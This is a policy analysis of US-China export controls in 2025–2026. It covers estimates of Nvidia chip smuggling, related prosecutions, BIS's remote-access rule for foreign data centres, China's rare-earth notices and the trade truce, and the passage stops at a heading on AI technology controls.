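*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, gives the highest estimate: restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and an eight-chip Blackwell server about 14. If the estimate covers only the servers, it corresponds to between 0.8 and 1.2 million chips, and fewer if it includes cooling. Even the lower number of chips would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire 2025 output, by SemiAnalysis's high estimate of that output.

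Much of the data behind the estimate is private, but some of it comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so Nanos and colleagues also look at prices. Servers traded through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that about $11 billion of this trade is visible in the public statistics for 2026.

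$11 billion buys 27,500 eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips. Those chips would draw roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes that these statistics miss, and Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source. The $11 billion may also include some lawful trade, because TSMC also makes the licensed H200 in Taiwan. Servers containing 40,000 H200s would be worth perhaps $1.5 billion.

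Earlier estimates were lower. In a June 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This is compatible with the 1.5-gigawatt estimate if smuggling grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, as the jump in average server prices in 2026 suggests. But the 1.5-gigawatt estimate comes from one firm, and outsiders can check only part of it.

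*Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in models from Chinese developers. Such traces can show which chips a laboratory used, but they would presumably look the same whether the chips were rented in Malaysia or smuggled into China. Financing documents are more specific about location. Grunewald cites Chinese filings that describe Moonshot AI as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

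### The prosecutions and the Nvidia controversy

Court cases cover only part of the suspected trade, but the sums involved have grown. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok firm, OBON, received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so they probably did not all stay there.

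Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. One of them, the chief executive of Aperia, has pleaded not guilty. Aperia was among Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed's case shows how hard it is to trace a shipment. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many chips those warehouses held. Yet two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

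The case became a political problem for Nvidia in November 2026, when the company opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The investigation mattered for export policy because Huang had lobbied for sales to China and said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling. Grunewald also cites reports that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce Department officials about their Megaspeed investigation, and that the Justice Department then took it over.

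Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he had learned of the government's investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. In the transcript published by Hendrix, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, treats smuggling and remote access as parts of one problem, although remote access, unlike smuggling, had been legal.

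### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had tried a broader solution in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, so that no third country could build up a large surplus for China to use.

| Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost no limits |
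| Most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, India, Poland and the Gulf states | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 (about 50,000 H100s), with more for approved operators |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Small orders in the middle group would not have counted towards the cap. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

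The tiers offended friendly governments. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, even though goods move freely among all of them. Morrison Foerster recalls protests from partners and industry. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one. In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

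### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and replaces its country caps with a test of who a data centre's customers are. BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case.

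The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. American export law treats a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, which can require its own licence. If a data centre in Thailand starts with Thai customers and later gives Chinese companies more than the threshold, the owner or operator must apply for a licence. The rule has no de minimis exemption, so an American chip remains controlled even when it is built into a foreign-made server.

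Sites that operate as a single system count together towards the licence threshold. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 400 H100s to Alibaba at one site and 400 to ByteDance at another. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold. But if the sites share work and copy data between them as a single system, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computers for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

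Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This puts the operator's future chip orders at risk more than its current service, perhaps partly because the rule's legal basis is open to dispute. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable, since BIS had told companies for years that selling computing time was not an export. Congress could settle the matter with a bill that the House passed in January. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

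"Commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show a user, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which depend on recommendations. It is also difficult for operators, because the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next.

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate and does not depend on who the data centre's customers are.

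The last part of the rule concerns chip factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had required foreign foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless its designer was on an approved list or evidence such as a low transistor count showed otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using an unfamiliar designer to get AI processors made abroad, as Huawei appears to have done at TSMC.

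The Nvidia controversy probably affected the timing of the rule more than its substance, since the House had passed its bill ten months earlier and BIS had been studying rentals since the summer. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* observed that issuing it could help the department answer its critics. The announcement, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual thing for an agency to put in its own press release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

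### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100s. It also equals 200 B300s, which would fill fewer than three of the company's 72-chip cabinets, or 85 Rubin chips, which would fill little more than one. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta, at a TPP of about 40,000 each, would total nearly eight times the threshold.

DeepSeek's V3 is a convenient measure of what such a cluster can do. On 758 H100s, its 2.788 million chip-hours of training would take:

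2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about five months

A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3 abroad without anyone needing a licence, although V3 dates from December 2024. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which took roughly ten times as many operations, would take more than four years on 758 H100s. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster more than 260 times as large. But the extra training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 took only 147,000 chip-hours, which 758 H100s could do in eight days. The threshold rules out training a new frontier model but allows experiments and improvements to an existing one.

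The threshold restricts serving users much less than it restricts training. DeepSeek reported that in late February 2025 it ran V3 and R1 for all its users on an average of about 1,800 H800s. Three unconnected data centres, each just below the threshold, could have served those users. Demand has grown a great deal since, but a company can run copies of a finished model at many separate sites, whereas a training run needs fast links between all its chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a forecast by SemiAnalysis that Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their models overseas.

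### Whether third countries copy the controls

Malaysia comes closest to having a chip control of its own. In July 2025 it began to require a permit, and 30 days' notice to the authorities, for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips "of US origin". The limit to American chips suggests that the rule mainly serves American policy, since a country worried about what AI chips can do would control them wherever they came from. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the United States was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, which supports this reading. In a trade agreement signed that October, Malaysia also undertook to align itself with American export controls. Malaysia aligned under pressure, but it used its existing Strategic Trade Act of 2010 rather than copying the American law.

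Singapore has relied more on enforcing its rules than on changing them. Its government said in 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but would not let companies use deception to evade them from its territory. In line with that position, prosecutors charged the three men with fraud. They accuse the men of lying to suppliers, which would be a crime in Singapore even without US export controls. Singapore also has its own interest in preventing such deception, because much of its economy depends on a reputation as an honest place to trade.

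In the Gulf, Washington offered chips in return for security commitments. The Emirati company G42 had removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to the American ones as part of a plan for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, with security and reporting conditions. Each chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000, so each approval covered up to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the basic cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole country.

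None of these governments has adopted a TPP threshold or a test of where a cloud customer is headquartered, the two features that would most clearly indicate copying. They also have little reason to want a chip control for its own sake, because they do not make advanced AI chips and they gain from hosting them, whoever rents them.

The November rule relies on threats. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system or listings of the companies involved. These threats are serious for Malaysia and Thailand, which export a great deal to the United States. But Malaysia introduced its permit and signed its agreement, and it is still among the five countries that need licences. The MATCH Act would lift American controls from an ally that adopted its own. If BIS offers no similar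 way off its list, other governments may conclude that cooperation gains them little.

### Costs, evasion and lost customers

Companies reacted before BIS had refused any applications under the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not ship existing orders, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis puts the total cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business will resume once licences arrive, so the lasting loss should be smaller.

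Much of the burden falls on companies with no ties to China. A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers now needs a licence for its chips, while an American cloud company building in the same country only has to meet reporting requirements. Operators also have to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, warned cloud companies to expect more customer checks and documentation for individual transactions if that bill became law, and the BIS rule requires much of the same work. Nvidia should suffer less, because demand elsewhere exceeds what it can make.

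Enforcement will be easier for rentals than for smuggling. A rented cluster needs a building, a power contract and a paying tenant, and large operators have a strong reason to comply because they want to buy the next generation of chips. But the licence requirement depends on "knowledge", and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a friendly intermediary. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia. Nvidia struggled to count a single customer's servers even with that customer's cooperation, and officials will find it harder to learn who is using servers and for what. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new control applies to exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it seems not to cover this.

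The rule could also push Chinese companies towards options that are worse for Washington. The US can press the owner of a chip rented in Johor to cut off the tenant at a day's notice, which it can't do with a smuggled chip. Companies that lose their rented chips may order more from Huawei or pay more for smuggled chips, which would make smuggling more profitable. Huawei is so short of memory, though, that extra orders would mostly raise its prices for now. The shortage also makes it hard for Huawei to supply the Southeast Asian operators that lose access to Nvidia. The rule therefore seems likely to reduce the computing power available to Chinese laboratories over the next year or so, particularly for training. Its effect after that depends on Huawei's supply and on how far smuggled chips replace rented ones.

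Advance warning gave some companies time to prepare. Four days before BIS filed the rule, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). Chinese factories had similarly stocked up on equipment before the Dutch and Japanese equipment rules took effect. But companies can't stockpile computing time, and a lease signed in early November is worth much less if the operator has to get a licence by February.

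### Beijing's reply

China objected within a day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson accusing the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promising countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for American laws that apply abroad.

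By early December Beijing had not announced any of the countermeasures it had threatened. One reason may be timing, since the warning came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A conditional threat is useful in a negotiation, and the February deadline for existing rentals leaves time to negotiate. Beijing could also respond by letting in more of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would replace some of the rented chips but expose Huawei and Cambricon to more competition.

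MOFCOM's complaint about interference in other countries' trade is less persuasive because China claimed a similar power in October 2025, over foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths.

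## China's rare-earth rules of October 2025

The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Most are fairly common in the earth's crust, but separating them takes hundreds of repeated chemical steps. *China's Rare Earth Exports Dominance*, from the Indian research institute ORCA, puts China's share at nearly 70% of mining and 90% of processing. China's share of refining is even higher for dysprosium and terbium, two of the scarcer elements.

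The most important use of rare earths is in permanent magnets. Neodymium-iron-boron magnets are the strongest on the market, but they weaken as they heat up. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium lets them work in a hot motor. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate even more heat, which suits them to missiles and jet engines. The Congressional Research Service has estimated that one F-35 fighter contains about 417 kilograms of rare earths.

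Chipmaking equipment also needs rare earths. ASML's newer immersion machines float the wafer on a magnetic field and move it with magnetic motors, because the wafer has to accelerate, stop and line up to within a nanometre or two. Factories also lay down thin films by sputtering, in which ions knock atoms off a metal plate, called a target, and onto the wafer. Some targets are made of rare earths. Yttrium compounds line the chambers of etching machines because they resist the corrosive gas inside.

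### Notices 61 and 62

MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) introduced export licences in April for seven rare-earth elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Under the Export Control Law, the end user also had to promise not to pass these elements on without permission. But foreign companies did not need a Chinese licence to export the products they made from them. On 9 October, MOFCOM published a package of new controls, two of which went much further.

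MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) extended Chinese licensing to trade between foreign countries. A company outside China would need MOFCOM's permission to send any of these items to another country:

- a foreign-made magnet, a part containing such a magnet, or a sputtering target, if listed Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of its value
- a listed item made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets
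- a listed item that comes from China itself

The last clause took effect at once, and the other two were to follow on 1 December. CSET's English translation wrongly limits the technology clause to goods that also use Chinese rare earths. The Chinese text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号 公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025), has no such condition. A Korean factory that used Chinese magnet-making technology could therefore need a Chinese licence to export dysprosium magnets made entirely from Australian ore.

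MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users, for weapons of mass destruction and for anything that improves military potential. It would also refuse companies on its control list or watch list, and subsidiaries in which they hold 50% or more. It would decide case by case on items for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for those chips. It would do the same for research on AI "with potential military uses".

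The notice does not define AI or potential military use, and nearly any general-purpose model could be useful to an army. It is hard to say how the clause would work in practice. AI developers mostly buy finished servers, where the rare-earth magnets are in the disk drives and cooling fans.

Notice 62, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第62号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), controls exports of technology for rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making and recycling, including drawings and process settings, as well as the skills needed to assemble and repair production lines. "Export" includes teaching, joint research, employment and sharing the technology with a foreigner inside China. Chinese citizens need a licence before they give any substantial help to rare-earth work abroad. The notice exempts basic research and technology already in the public domain, but publishing controlled technology without permission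 is an offence.

Many of these technologies had been in China's export catalogue since 2001. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, a translation of an essay by the Beijing trade-law professor Cui Fan, explains that the catalogue applies only when technology crosses the border. Notice 62 added controls under the Export Control Law, which also covers disclosures to foreigners within China.

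### The American counterparts

| Chinese clause | Nearest American device | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese content of 0.1% or more | De minimis rule (25%, 10% or zero) | China sets one threshold for all destinations, but for far fewer products |
| Goods made abroad with Chinese technology | Foreign direct product rule | The American rule also covers goods made with American equipment |
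| Subsidiaries held at 50% or more | Affiliates Rule | The American rule adds together the stakes of several listed owners |
| Refusal for foreign military users | Military end-user rule | China's applies to every foreign military, the American one to a handful of countries |
| Review for 14-nanometre logic and 256-layer memory | October 2022 limits at 16 or 14 nanometres and 128 layers | China's applies to chip plants anywhere abroad, the American limits to plants in China |
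| Telling foreigners inside China | "Deemed export" rule | China's covers only rare-earth technology |
| Help from Chinese citizens abroad | October 2022 limits on American citizens and residents | China's concerns rare-earth work, the American limits advanced chipmaking in China |

On 12 October, MOFCOM responded to questions about the notices by saying that the American de minimis threshold goes as low as 0%, and that the American control list has over 3,000 items against about 900 on China's. Both points are fair, but the zero threshold applies only to certain goods and destinations, while China's 0.1% threshold would apply even to a shipment from Germany to France. China's rules also had no list of trusted countries like the 42 that Japan exempts from individual licences for chipmaking equipment.

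The notice is also much less detailed than the American rules. BIS publishes a method for calculating the American share of a foreign product's value. MOFCOM gave a threshold but no rule on which price to use for the metal, and offered an email address for questions. Cui regards the Chinese approach as more restrained, because the 2024 regulations on dual-use items let MOFCOM control particular foreign-made goods without automatically controlling all of them. The scope has been more restrained so far, but foreign companies can't tell which product MOFCOM will control next.

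The American and Chinese rules differ most in enforcement. In April 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for supplying Huawei, without a licence, with drives made in Singapore and Malaysia using controlled equipment. China has no comparable case. Its notice relies on sellers to give each buyer a written declaration of the product's Chinese rare-earth content, and on foreign companies' fear of losing their supply.

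### A Dutch machine for a Taiwanese factory

Suppose a Dutch company builds a €70 million lithography machine for a chip factory in Taiwan. Its motors use Chinese magnets that contain €10,000 worth of dysprosium (both amounts are invented). The neodymium in the magnets doesn't count towards the threshold because it is not a listed metal.

If the Dutch company sends a loose Chinese magnet to Taiwan as a spare, it needs a Chinese licence whatever the magnet is worth, because the magnet is a listed item from China. A replacement motor assembled in the Netherlands is a component containing listed magnets, so the 0.1% test applies. If the motor costs €200,000 and contains €1,000 of dysprosium, the share is

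1,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.5%

and the company needs a licence for the motor as well. For the whole machine the share is

10,000 ÷ 70,000,000 ≈ 0.014%

which is well below the threshold. The dysprosium would have to be worth €70,000 to reach it.

It isn't clear whether the notice covers complete machines. The list names magnets, targets and "parts, components, and modules". Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025) reproduces MOFCOM's assurance that the foreign-made goods covered were strictly limited to magnets, related components and targets. But the model declaration for sellers extends the control to any item that "can be used independently" and exceeds the 0.1% threshold. A small drone might well exceed it, while an expensive lithography machine probably wouldn't.

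The motor would face case-by-case review if it were going to a factory making 3-nanometre chips. The notice covers all places outside the mainland's customs border, so it applies to Taiwan but would not apply if the same motor went to a factory in Shanghai. For chipmaking, the rule would have worked mainly through spare parts. Late delivery of a new machine disrupts a plant less than the stoppage of one already in use, which is also why the proposed American ban on servicing worries Chinese chipmakers.

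### From the Affiliates Rule to the truce

On 29 September 2025, ten days before the Chinese notices, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the export restrictions on listed companies to any company at least half owned by them. The rule added together the stakes of all listed owners, so a chip designer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another faced the same restrictions as its owners. BIS took the 50% test from the Treasury, which had used it for years in financial sanctions.

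Cui estimates that the rule raised the number of Chinese entities under these controls from just over 1,100 to many thousands. American exporters complained that they could no longer tell which customers were affected. On 30 September the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the listed Chinese company Wingtech. According to MOFCOM, Dutch court documents show that American officials had urged the Netherlands to replace Nexperia's Chinese chief executive so that the company could avoid the rule. The Dutch government cited management failings at the company as its reason for intervening.

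American officials said the notices of 9 October were unexpected. Cui finds their reaction surprising because, by his count, Washington had introduced about 20 new restrictions since trade talks in Madrid in mid-September, including several batches of Entity List additions. Which side escalated depends largely on the starting date chosen, since China had also listed American companies in late September.

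Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on all critical software. Within days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the tariff "does not have to happen" (RTHK, 2025). Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. According to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025), MOFCOM suspended notice 61 on 7 November, more than three weeks before its two broadest clauses were to take effect. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November. Both suspensions were for a year.

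In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the wider arrangement by two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same end date for the Chinese suspension. Unless the governments agree otherwise, both sides' rules will return at the same time.

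### What the truce left in force

| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| October 2025 package, including notices 61 and 62 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military (December 2024) | In force |
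| Export controls on 16 American entities (April 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Restrictions on 11 companies on the unreliable entity list | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls on ten American companies (June 2026) | Not part of the suspensions |

China's suspensions leave some licence requirements in place. Exporters no longer face an outright ban on supplying the 16 American entities, but they must still apply for a licence, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The October package would also have added five rare earths to the original seven. Its suspension leaves those five outside the controls, but exporters still need a licence for the original seven, which include the more valuable dysprosium and terbium.

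MOFCOM has eased the April licensing but kept it in place. MOFCOM (2025) confirmed in December that it had approved some general licences, which cover repeated shipments. Deliveries remain uneven. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) reports that in June 2026 exports of rare earths and related products to the United States were 49% lower than a year earlier, while those to the Netherlands were 121% higher. These figures are by weight, so they mostly reflect the cheaper, more abundant elements and are a poor guide to dysprosium exports.

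Licensing also gives China information about foreign industry. Researchers at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI cite a 2025 survey in which European importers complained that MOFCOM asked how they would use the materials, and in some cases for photographs of production lines. This is another example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. The effect would have been greater under notice 61, because foreign companies would have had to tell MOFCOM about sales between them.

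The truce covers only particular measures, as China showed in June 2026 when it imposed export controls on ten US companies. CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026) quotes MOFCOM as calling the controls a response to the US adding names to its list of Chinese military companies. Neither government ended the truce over the controls.

### Copied form, retaliatory timing

The argument that China copied the American rules rests on the text of its notice, which combines a content threshold, a technology clause and a 50% ownership test. Its chip clause sets a size threshold for logic chips and a layer threshold for memory chips, as BIS did in 2022, though China doubled the number of layers. *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the notice as a combination of extraterritorial application, minimum share and direct product,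 which are the Chinese terms for the American mechanisms.

Rao (2025), in *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare*, finds that China's export controls, sanctions and investment reviews closely parallel American ones, and argues that Beijing is reproducing the tools Washington has used against it. China's commerce ministry calls its rare-earth controls common international practice. That is defensible for licensing in general, but SIPRI's researchers point out that only the United States had previously claimed this kind of authority over goods abroad.

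The timing and the bargain suggest that China was retaliating. It acted ten days after the Affiliates Rule, complained about the rule by name, and gave up its own measure in exchange for the rule's suspension. Cui calls the notices a reciprocal response. MOFCOM denies that they target any country, but its own complaints make this hard to believe.

Even so, ten days is too short for MOFCOM to have written the whole package, especially since China was on holiday from 1 to 8 October. The legal power behind notice 61 had existed since December 2024, and MOFCOM says it told other governments about the controls in advance. Most likely officials had a draft ready, and the Affiliates Rule prompted them to issue it when they did. They may have added the ownership test after the rule came out. In the Chinese text, the test is a short parenthesis after the mention of listed companies, so it could have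 been added quickly.

China might have wanted such a rule even if the American one had never existed. MOFCOM's stated reason, published in SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025), is that foreign companies had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users. If that is true, China had its own reason to control the materials after export. Chinese discussion of withholding rare earths from products used against China goes back at least to 2019, according to SIPRI's researchers, and China had already cut supplies to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010.

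Experts disagree about how much weight to give these domestic reasons. Lee and Hermann Chen (2026), in *How China's export controls are changing in the context of strategic adjustments*, consider the measures mainly reactive. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, argues that they also reflect China's own character as a power and aim both to compel rivals and to deny them capabilities. A study for the Dutch government by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) takes a middle position, finding that Beijing adjusts its controls to what other states do, especially the United States, but also uses them to keep more valuable production at home.

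China's behaviour since the truce supports this middle position. MOFCOM suspended the October rules, as one would expect if it had adopted them for bargaining. But it kept the April licences, which it had introduced two days after Trump's tariff announcement, even though Washington had since withdrawn most of those tariffs, so a retaliatory measure has become a permanent control. In early 2026 China also banned dual-use exports to Japan's military after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to American chip rules.

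IANS's *China tightens export curbs on key products to gain geopolitical clout* (2026) summarises a November 2026 article in *The Diplomat*, which argues that Beijing condemns American export controls while modelling its own on them, and that it also uses its own controls against India and Japan. The Indian examples, such as tunnel-boring machines and battery technology, support only part of this argument, because China had a motive to keep industrial equipment from a rising manufacturing competitor even without an American example.

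Shi and He (2026), in *US Export Controls, Extraterritorial Application of Law*, argue that the United States has no sound basis for treating goods as if they had a nationality that follows them around the world. Yet they recommend that China refine its own rules of origin so that its export control law can apply more widely. The two Peking University lawyers submitted the Chinese original to a journal on 30 September 2025, nine days before MOFCOM claimed authority over foreign goods because of their Chinese content. Their article is not evidence of what MOFCOM's drafters were thinking, but it does show that Chinese lawyers were studying the American rules closely for ways to improve their own law, which is how legal rules usually spread between countries.

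### How far the minerals moved American chip policy

China's leverage over American export controls first became visible in the spring of 2025. In late May, Washington told three suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers, reportedly because China was slow to resume rare-earth exports. In London that June, China agreed to approve qualifying licence applications, and the United States agreed to withdraw several restrictions, including the software ban. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington responded to Chinese concerns about its export controls, after insisting for years that they were a non-negotiable security matter. The H20 licences followed in July, and Lutnick linked them to rare-earth magnets.

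Beijing got more in the truce that autumn. BIS suspended a rule that reached thousands of companies, and Trump dropped the threat of software controls. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that, to protect the truce, the administration had also shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign and did not plan major new export controls. Rare earths were probably the main reason for these concessions, because a halt in magnet deliveries can close a car factory within weeks, but Trump also wanted soybean sales and a summit.

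Beijing obtained relief mostly from recent measures. The Affiliates Rule was six weeks old when BIS suspended it, and the software ban had lasted about as long. The limits on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, which constrain Chinese AI much more, stayed in place. Washington did relax its policy on the H200, but Beijing had not been asking for that chip.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing, the most important American chip measure of the year, shows a further limit to China's rare-earth leverage. BIS filed it a week after the two sides had extended their suspensions and days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen, so the fear of losing rare earths did not rule out every significant new control. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November, eight days after the rule, MOFCOM renewed a concession by extending the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban, as Global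 Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

The deterrent may still have influenced the rule's design. BIS chose case-by-case review over a presumption of denial, gave existing data centres 90 days, and regulated chips in third countries rather than adding Chinese companies to a list. But there were other good reasons for each, and no published evidence connects these choices to rare earths.

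Beijing also has reason to use its rare-earth controls sparingly. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, calls the leverage they provide "self-eroding", because every restriction encourages buyers to find other suppliers. The Pentagon became a shareholder in the American producer MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price, and the Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia that year. But new refineries and magnet plants take years to reach full output, so China's position should remain strong for some time.

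Global Trade Alert's *China* entry for notice 61 now gives 11 January 2027 as the effective date. The Affiliates Rule would return at the same time, five weeks before foreign data centres must have licences for their Chinese customers.

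## China's draft controls on AI technology and the American control on model weights

China's rare-earth rules cover materials that foreign industries need. On 16 October 2026 China also proposed controls on AI technology, when MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those it prohibits or restricts from export. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

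In January 2025, the United States had written a narrower control, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. It never enforced the control and formally repealed it a month after the Chinese draft appeared.

### Models, agents, clusters and chips

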